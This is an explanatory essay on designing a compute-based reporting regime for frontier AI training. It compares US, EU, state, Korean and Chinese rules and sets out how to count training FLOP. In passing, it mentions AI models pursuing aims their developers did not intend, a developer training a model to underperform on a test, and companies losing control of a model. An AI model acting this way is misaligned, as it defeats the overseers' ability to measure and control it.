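# Designing a high-threshold reporting regime for frontier AI training compute that governments would accept

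## What a compute reporting regime is and what it is for

A compute reporting regime is a set of rules that requires a company to tell a government when it trains, or plans to train, an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. The company does not need the government's permission to proceed. The European Union has such a requirement, and the United States had one by presidential order until January 2025, in both cases as part of a larger package. Whether rival governments could share a regime is a harder question, and the answer depends largely on details, starting with what exactly the company has to count.

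### Training compute

An AI model is an enormous collection of numbers called parameters. Engineers train it by repeatedly feeding it data and adjusting the parameters to improve its output. The total amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

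This total is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers give in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Chip speed is then the speedometer reading. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip for AI data centres that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, training a model with 10^26 FLOP, the number at the centre of much of the debate, would take about 10,000 such chips a year.

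The biggest models already exceed that. According to Our World in Data, which charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI, the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Its highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026.

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text, and picks up broad knowledge. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the developer sets the model tasks and rewards it for good results. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the compute for fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, at around 1% of pretraining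 in the usual case, and they recommended that regulators measure pretraining alone. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* says that developers of all the major general-purpose models now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, so leaving the later stages out of the count looks less safe than it did in 2024.

### Four duties that can hang on one number

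A compute threshold determines which companies a rule covers, but what those companies must do is a separate choice. Much of the hostility to compute thresholds is directed at one possible requirement, not at the threshold itself.

A duty to report requires a company to tell an authority about a training run. A duty to test also requires it to check the model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. A licence requires it to get official approval before it trains or releases the model. A cap forbids runs above the compute threshold. Some proposals combine several of these. Pistillo and colleagues describe an American bill of 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have required developers of smaller models to register them and run standard tests, and developers of larger ones to get a permit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper,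 proposes a cap in the form of "pause thresholds" to stop dangerous training before it happens.

Reporting is the least demanding of the four, mostly because it does the least harm if the threshold is set in the wrong place. Suppose a model crosses the threshold and turns out to be harmless. Under a reporting duty, the company filled in an unnecessary form. A testing duty would have used up money and staff time, a licence procedure could have delayed the model by months, and a cap would have prevented it from being built. Reporting also requires less of the government. A reporting office needs people who can read a filing and keep it secret, while a licensing office needs people who can judge whether a model will be safe before anyone has trained or released it. Pistillo and colleagues note that even the best current evaluations cannot reliably predict what a model will do once it is in use.

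Heim and Koessler turn this into a general principle that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. They add that, other things equal, stricter duties call for higher thresholds. By their logic, a duty as light as reporting could apply at quite a low threshold. The reason for setting a high one is instead political, because a government that would never let a rival look over its whole AI industry might accept reports on a handful of giant training runs.

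Reporting rules can still put pressure on companies to do more than report. The American order required companies to share the results of any red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but did not require them to do any. Heim and Koessler observe that the duty nonetheless pushed companies strongly towards red-teaming, since a blank answer would look irresponsible. Another worry is that reporting could lead to stricter regulation. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a path that begins with companies notifying the government of large runs, moves on to compulsory risk assessments, and could end with regulators approving each run in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Belfield presents this as an attraction, but a company or government that dislikes licences will see it as a reason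 to reject even notification.

### Why count arithmetic at all

Governments worry about what models can do, not about computation itself. The case for counting compute anyway reached its full form in 2024 and 2025. Lennart Heim co-wrote both of its main statements, the paper with Koessler and the article with Pistillo, so they are closer to one argument than to two independent ones.

The argument for using training compute as a proxy for risk starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss (roughly, the error in its predictions) falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, from misuse or from the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The links from compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk are all loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy"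 for risk.

Capability can also arrive in jumps. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of the language model GPT-3. Its early versions got almost nothing right on a test of simple sums until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores rose sharply. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing marking. If the jumps are real, governments can't tell from compute which abilities a bigger model will have, but the possibility of a surprise is a fairly good reason to want to know when someone is training one.

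The rest of the case is practical, and to my mind's eye of a regulator it would be the stronger half.

Developers plan large training runs months ahead, and they can make a decent estimate of a run's compute from the model's design and the amount of data before training begins. Test results, by contrast, are available only once there is a model to test. Because large runs are expensive, a high compute threshold also excludes universities and small firms without a written exemption. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that chip time cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10^26, assuming optimistic rental prices and excluding staff.

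Outsiders can also measure compute. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, which creates a record that the developer doesn't control and that reveals little about how the model works. It is also hard to fake a low compute figure. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test, but a developer that cuts compute while keeping the same methods gets a worse model.

All of this supports using compute only as a first filter. Similarly, European law requires online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. The law uses the user count to select platforms for closer examination, not to judge whether they are dangerous.

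*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the best-known critic, the AI researcher Sara Hooker, as saying that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which would make fixed thresholds shortsighted. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker mistakes what the thresholds are for. Their reply seems right about the uncertainty, since thresholds that serve as a filter can tolerate a lot of error, but it is weaker on the rapid change. They expected any change to be gradual, and doubted that improvements made after pretraining would let a model skip several generations of scaling.

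By then progress was already speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast as before. Developers turned to reinforcement learning at roughly the same time, which suggests but doesn't prove that it caused the speedup. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) already uses pretraining compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, and *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design may take only 10^24 in another that does more computation while answering. Training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability, but it keeps its practical advantages, and *Beyond Training* still treats compute thresholds as a useful first screen.

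### What a government gets out of it

A reporting regime mainly lets a government learn about new leading models earlier. Belfield points out that, until recently, governments learned about such a model when the company announced it, unless the company chose to tell them sooner. With a few months' notice, a government can line up people to test the model or warn the agencies that defend its networks.

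Through reporting, a government also learns who is training what, which is otherwise hard to find out. Our World in Data reports that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training compute, and many of the gaps are among the newest leading models. Anthropic's own *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI companies.

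The most modest benefit of reporting is a list of company contacts. If someone steals a model or uses one in a serious cyberattack, officials need to know already which company to call and who there can answer. The list is still fairly useful if the threshold is badly placed, because a company joins it as soon as one of its models crosses the threshold, even if the model that later causes trouble did not.

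None of this makes a model safer by itself. Somebody has to read the reports and be able to act on them.

### Narrow, useful, acceptable

A reporting regime that rival governments could share must be narrow, useful and acceptable. It is narrow if it covers only a few companies, useful if the models they report include the ones that matter, and acceptable if those governments, above all the United States and China, would join and stay.

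When Belfield was writing, frontier training was so expensive that regulation could focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies in the world, each capable of one or two such runs a year. But a fixed compute threshold will cover more models over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. One company may train many of these models, so the number of companies covered could be smaller. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

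Keeping the regime useful can require the opposite, lowering the threshold. Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold will miss models it would once have caught. Heim and Koessler considered both pressures and concluded that it is not obvious whether a threshold should move up or down.

This conflict can become severe within a few years. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in two and a half years. The price of computation would also fall by more than half in that time if the trend Heim and Koessler report continues. If the threshold were lowered to keep covering the same capability, the cost of a training run at the threshold would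 fall from $70 million to about $3 million, which a great many organisations can afford.

One way out is to define the models that matter as the most capable at the time, rather than all those above a fixed level of ability. The threshold can then rise with the frontier and still cover few models. This works only while the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most compute. That assumption was weakened in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

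Governments have reasons to want both a high and a low threshold. A government gives up less when the rule covers three of its companies than when it covers fifty, which favours a high threshold. But it also wants something in return for its own companies' secrets, and reports that leave out a rival's best models are not worth much, which favours a lower one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds in general as pragmatic compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Rival governments must also each believe that the compromise does not favour the other.

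## The thresholds already in law and in bills

Several governments have put a compute threshold into law, and American legislators have proposed more in bills. No government negotiated its threshold with a rival, but these rules are the best evidence of what legislators will accept. Few of them require a company to report that a large training run is under way. Most use training compute to decide which companies the law covers, then require those companies to write safety plans and report accidents.

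### The American order of 2023

The figure of 10^26 FLOP comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a model using more than that much training compute. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they protected them, and share any red-teaming results.

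The order also had a hardware trigger, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts at 10^20 operations a second and 100 gigabits a second of networking. Owners of clusters above those figures had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The computing threshold is the theoretical peak of about 320,000 A100 chips, which at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The government could therefore learn that someone had the capacity for a very large training run before the run began.

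The order required ongoing reports. A 2024 draft rule would have made them quarterly, but it never took effect. The order set no penalty of its own and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the order showed that compute-based reporting was workable for an administration, although nobody tested whether the reports were accurate or complete. That conclusion seems a little generous, because the order lasted less than fifteen months and, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, no model released in that time had used 10^26 operations. The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the revocation.

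### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the closest thing now in force to a compute reporting regime. It has rules for all "general-purpose" models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". A model belongs in the stricter class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice can be due before training has finished.

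Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. With its notice, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the stricter rules apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Act lists factors the Commission should consider, including the model's size, test results and number of users. If at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model, the Act presumes that its reach is large. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons.

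This discretion can catch dangerous models that a fixed threshold would narrowly miss. It works because one authority decides for its own market. Two rival governments would probably find it much harder to accept, since each would have to trust the other's judgement about which models matter.

Developers in the stricter class must also test their models, reduce the risks they find, secure the weights and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

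Rijo's October 2026 account still gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP, so that year's debates hadn't changed it. The rule looks narrower if one counts developers rather than models. Rijo cites Epoch AI's tally of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, which came from only 12 developers.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the American threshold of 10^26 operations. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than that, and a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained one and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish basic information about a new frontier model when they release it. Large ones must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and send the state's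 Office of Emergency Services a regular summary of the risks from using their models internally.

Under SB 53, most reports that the state receives on a deadline are about accidents. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours to report it to law enforcement if it poses an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not require a company to notify the state that a model has crossed 10^26, or to report a compute figure at all.

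California passed related laws in 2026 without changing that trigger. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

New York changed the thresholds in its RAISE Act. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 required both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, but it also covered some cheaper models trained on a frontier model's outputs. The amended version, signed in March 2026, uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It takes effect in January 2027.

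The amendment made it easier to comply with both states' rules, but it also dropped the only clause that directly addressed cheap copies of expensive models. That looks like a real loss now that developers can build such capable models with so little compute.

New York is stricter than California on deadlines. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison from June 2026, developers there have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. Large developers must also keep an up-to-date filing on their ownership and business details with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. This filing is close to the list of company contacts described earlier as the most modest benefit of reporting.

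Illinois's SB 315 had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's signature in June. It has the same 10^26 threshold and 72-hour deadline and a similar ownership filing, but it also requires audits by an outside firm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists similar bills at earlier stages in Michigan and Massachusetts. It also finds that states have rejected the most burdensome proposals, such as California's SB 1047 of 2024 with its compulsory "kill switch", and enacted the ones closest to what companies already do. That is fairly encouraging for a light reporting rule, but less so for a rule meant to produce new information.

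### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. It also adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights, so a model can exceed the threshold without being subject to the duty.

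A covered company must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Compute triggers this report, but the report covers risk management rather than the training run. The Act leaves the details of the submission to the ministry. Large foreign companies with no office in Korea must appoint an agent there, whose tasks include handling these submissions.

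The penalties are far smaller than Europe's. The ministry can order a company to comply, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Fines are on hold because the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year. A company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations will care about its relationship with the government, not the fine.

### The federal bills of 2026

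The United States currently has no federal compute-based duty and relies on voluntary arrangements, such as Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the order lets companies submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. In September the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Trump that, according to Lau and colleagues, commits them to internal controls and outside auditors.

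On 4 June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of a firmer federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, which also covers jobs, fraud and research. Its frontier rules start from the same 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a company would also need more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, a test that the state laws lack. Those with revenue above $500 million would count as large developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Incident reports would go within 15 days to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

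The bipartisan draft satisfied hardly anyone. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, but also called the draft the best chance yet of significant federal action.

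In July the sponsors took the frontier rules out of the package, reworked them and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier developer is any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or has begun to. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heavier duties depend on money, measured over the previous three years:

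- A **large** frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A **very large** one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents within 72 hours to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Large developers would also have to have a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and provide a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Very large developers would have to be assessed continually by a licensed outside organisation. Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day.

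The bill also has a registration duty that the June draft lacked. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, and would face a penalty of $10,000 a day for doing so. Unlike a licensing requirement, the registration clause contains no power to reject a complete filing. The statement covers the company's names, addresses and main owners, plus three people to contact, but not training compute.

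Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". The spending tests help keep it narrow, but a company that never starts a run above 10^26 isn't covered, however much it spends.

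A worse gap is that the incident rule applies only to frontier models, so a registered company would not have to report losing control of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. This case is realistic if most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below 10^26, as IT之家 reported in its coverage of Anthropic's December disclosure.

The bill also goes well beyond reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and the summary names the California,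 New York and Illinois measures as the targets. Companies that fear reporting is a first step towards control can cite this bill, which contains both.

The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a month later Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, was still pushing for a September committee session to amend and vote on the bill, and hoped to add rules on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by 17 September none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

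The Senate's main proposal has no compute threshold. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act (S. 5061) would cover any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten national security or public safety. King & Spalding say that developers would have to enter such models in a public register and give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day. Developers would not need the agency's approval. A Republican objection blocked Warner's AI safety bill in the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

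Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate group of senators was drafting a tougher bill, which would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. By the end of September, it was unclear whether the group could even introduce a bill before the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

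### China files services, not training runs

China's published AI rules impose no duties based on training compute. Under them, a company can train a model of any size without notifying anyone. Its duties begin when it offers a service to the public.

The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices the internet. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them within ten working days of launch. The filing describes the algorithm's type and use and includes the company's own safety assessment.

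Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. Services of the same sensitive kind need a security assessment as well as an algorithm filing. In practice, a developer applies to the regulator's provincial office and waits for clearance before launching. The accompanying technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, including politically. A company that builds its product on someone else's cleared model only has to register with the local office.

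Fines under the algorithm rules run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). The regulator can also order a company to suspend its generative AI service, which would hurt the company much more than a fine.

This system is in some ways much more demanding than anything in American law, because services must be cleared before launch. It also covers far more than a high compute threshold would, and by March 2025 the regulator had cleared 346 generative AI services. Yet the rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could keep its strongest model for its own researchers and file nothing. Chinese officials and companies are used to filings, which would help with a shared regime, but reporting training compute would be a new kind of duty there.

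### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Main duty towards the authority | Recipient and deadline | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological-sequence models; clusters above 10^20 operations a second | Report training plans, security, red-team results and large clusters | Commerce Department; ongoing | None in the order itself | Revoked January 2025 |
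| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Notify the model; report serious incidents | European Commission; notice within two weeks | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Report incidents and internal-use risks | Office of Emergency Services; 15 days for incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
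| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Report incidents; file ownership details | Office in the Department of Financial Services; 72 hours for incidents | $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations; extra duties for large developers | Report incidents; file ownership details; undergo audits | State authorities; 72 hours for incidents | $3 million for repeat violations | Awaiting signature in June 2026 |
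| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP plus conditions on technology and risk | Submit results of risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT; details left to the ministry | 30 million won for ignoring an order | In force since January 2026; grace period on fines |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 operations and $50 million revenue; extra duties above $500 million | Report incidents; undergo audits | Center for AI Standards and Innovation; 15 days | $1 million a day | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
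| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 operations; extra duties by revenue and AI spending | Report incidents; large developers also register and report internal-use risks | Under Secretary of Commerce; 72 hours for incidents | $1 million a day for most violations | In the House since July 2026 |
| Secure AI Act (S. 5061) | Dangerous capability | Register the model; give access for testing | Standards institute for the register; security agency 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day | Blocked in the Senate |
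| China's filing rules | Public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | File the algorithm; pass a security assessment | Cyberspace Administration; algorithm filing within ten working days of launch | Small fines; suspension of service | In force since 2022 and 2023 |

Among the rules with a compute threshold, the American measures and South Korea's decree all use 10^26, and only the EU uses a lower figure. CSIS also finds wide agreement between American and international frameworks that developers should assess risks, reduce them and publish a safety framework. There is much less agreement on what a company must report to its government once it crosses the threshold. In the EU it must notify the government about the model, and in South Korea it must report how it manages risk. In California it may not have to report anything to the state until it has a risk summary to send or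 something goes wrong. China's rules cover far more companies but can miss a model that is never released to the public, while the FRONTIER Act would also cover internal use. Governments that wanted to share a regime could start from 10^26, which is already familiar, but outside the EU they would have to add the basic duty to report that a model has crossed it.

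## Counting the compute in a training run

Developers have to estimate how many operations went into a model, because no instrument in a data centre shows the number. Pistillo and colleagues found in 2025 that there was no agreed standard for doing this, and that most estimates covered only the final pretraining run. Such estimates are good enough for charting industry trends, but a legal threshold needs a rule that engineers in rival countries would apply in the same way. For a run near the threshold, small differences in the rule decide whether the company has to report.

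### Two methods

One method starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model processes text. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. A "dense" model uses all of its parameters for every token, but many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few parts of the network. If a model has 2 trillion parameters and uses 400 billion for each token, putting the total into the formula would overstate its training compute by a factor of five.

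The 6 comes from the two parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, using each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations per token. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to correct the model. It calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and carries the error back to the previous layer of the network. Each of these tasks takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4.

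The formula ignores some arithmetic, mainly computation that grows with the length of the texts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, compared it with a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. They warn that the formula would become less reliable if developers trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

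The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 989 trillion operations a second. During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish, and Erben and colleagues estimate that they usually reach 20% to 60% of peak speed. That share should include only useful work. Developers often calculate intermediate results twice to save memory, and the Commission doesn't count the repeats.

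### One run, counted twice

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer's records show that the run kept 25,000 H100 chips busy for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of peak speed:

25,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The two results differ by about 12%, much less than the average gap, a factor of 1.4, that Erben and colleagues report across 23 models for which both calculations were possible. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is 9.1 × 10^25.

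All of these figures are below 10^26. If the company then does reinforcement learning that uses 15% as much compute as pretraining, the parameter-based figure rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the company has to report. It wouldn't have to if the rule counted only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024. The choice of method matters too, because the hardware-based figure rises to only 9.8 × 10^25. The Commission lets developers use either method.

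Each method has a practical drawback. The parameter-based method gives a separate figure for every stage of training but requires the size of the model and its dataset, which companies like to keep secret. The hardware-based method reveals less and counts everything that ran on the chips. Erben and colleagues therefore prefer it for regulation, but it can't easily separate two jobs that share a chip, so every exclusion in a counting rule makes it harder to use.

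### Three sets of counting rules

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but it will base its enforcement on them. Their general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's statutory rule, a single sentence that covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sets out the rule it would like in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute.

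| Item | European Commission | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Counts under the general rule | Counts by name | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic data | Generating it counts, including discarded samples, unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Distillation | Training the larger model does not count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Failed runs | Do not count | Not mentioned | Do not count |
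| Continued training by the same developer | Adds to the model's total | Adds to the model's total | Not mentioned |
| Modification by another company | Modifier takes on duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Adds to the model's total, but the modifier must itself have used enough compute | Not mentioned |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Every operation counts equally | Integer and floating-point operations count, with no weighting | Every operation counts equally |

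### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

In reinforcement learning, a model must generate attempts at a task before it can be trained on them. Generating an attempt needs only forward passes, which take 2 operations per parameter per token, while training on it takes the full 6. Developers may generate far more text than they train on. If a developer generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on one, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every 6 used in training, so only 23% of the compute goes directly into updating the model.

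If the company in the example counted only that 23%, reinforcement learning would add about 3.5% to its total instead of 15%. The total would be 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is a more extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and learning from it took about 10^11, over 500 times fewer. They would count both, because the moves were useful only for training that program. The Commission's general rule also seems to cover both. SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes generating the moves, though a company could argue otherwise.

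Anthropic's figure for its 2026 models includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). That rules out the simplest explanation for the low number, that Anthropic counted only pretraining.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. Under the Commission's rule, if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a model of 400 billion active parameters takes 8 × 10^24 operations. If the developer has to generate 100 trillion tokens to get 10 trillion good ones, that takes 8 × 10^25 operations, nearly as many as the whole pretraining run in the example.

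Erben and colleagues, writing for the Commission's own research centre, recommended not counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They compare this data to human writing, which developers can also use in many models, and point out that an auditor would struggle to tell which model had generated the data. They also worried about treating companies that make their own data differently from companies that buy it. The Commission still counts this compute, in line with a recital of the AI Act that mentions synthetic data generation.

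The Commission's choice looks better for a reporting threshold, mostly because the boundary between synthetic data and reinforcement learning is unclear. Suppose a model writes ten answers and the developer trains it on the best one. Engineers could reasonably call that either a simple form of reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on synthetic data. Under SB 53, the label might decide whether the compute used to generate the nine rejected answers counts, whereas under a rule that counts both, the label doesn't matter.

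Counting the compute used to generate purchased data is harder. The buyer may not know how large the seller's model was or how many samples the seller threw away. The Commission's exemption for public data creates a smaller problem. A developer could publish its synthetic data to exclude that compute from its total, but few companies would give their rivals good training data to avoid filing a report.

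### Distillation and failed runs

Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^26 FLOP training the larger model and 5 × 10^25 training the smaller. The Commission does not add the 3 × 10^26 to the smaller model's total, although the compute used to generate the larger model's answers would seem to count as compute for synthetic data. SB 53 has no specific rule, but its reference to the "original training run" suggests counting the smaller model's own training.

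Leaving out the larger model's training is probably the only workable rule for counting a distilled model's compute. A developer that distils another company's model through an online service can't know how much compute went into it. Including the larger model's training would also mean that if ten smaller models were distilled from it, its full training compute would be counted towards each of them. When one company trains both models, it already has to report the large one. When different companies train them, the smaller model can be very capable and still fall well below the threshold, and no reasonable way of counting training compute will prevent this.

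The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum agree that failed runs should not count toward the total. Engineers learn from them, but the operations are not part of the finished model. It is harder to decide where an experiment ends. Under the Commission's rules, a synthetic data experiment is not counted if the developer discards all the results, but the whole batch may count if the developer trains the model on one sample in a hundred. A run that crashes and restarts from a saved copy is easier to classify. The compute used up to that copy should count because that work is still in the model.

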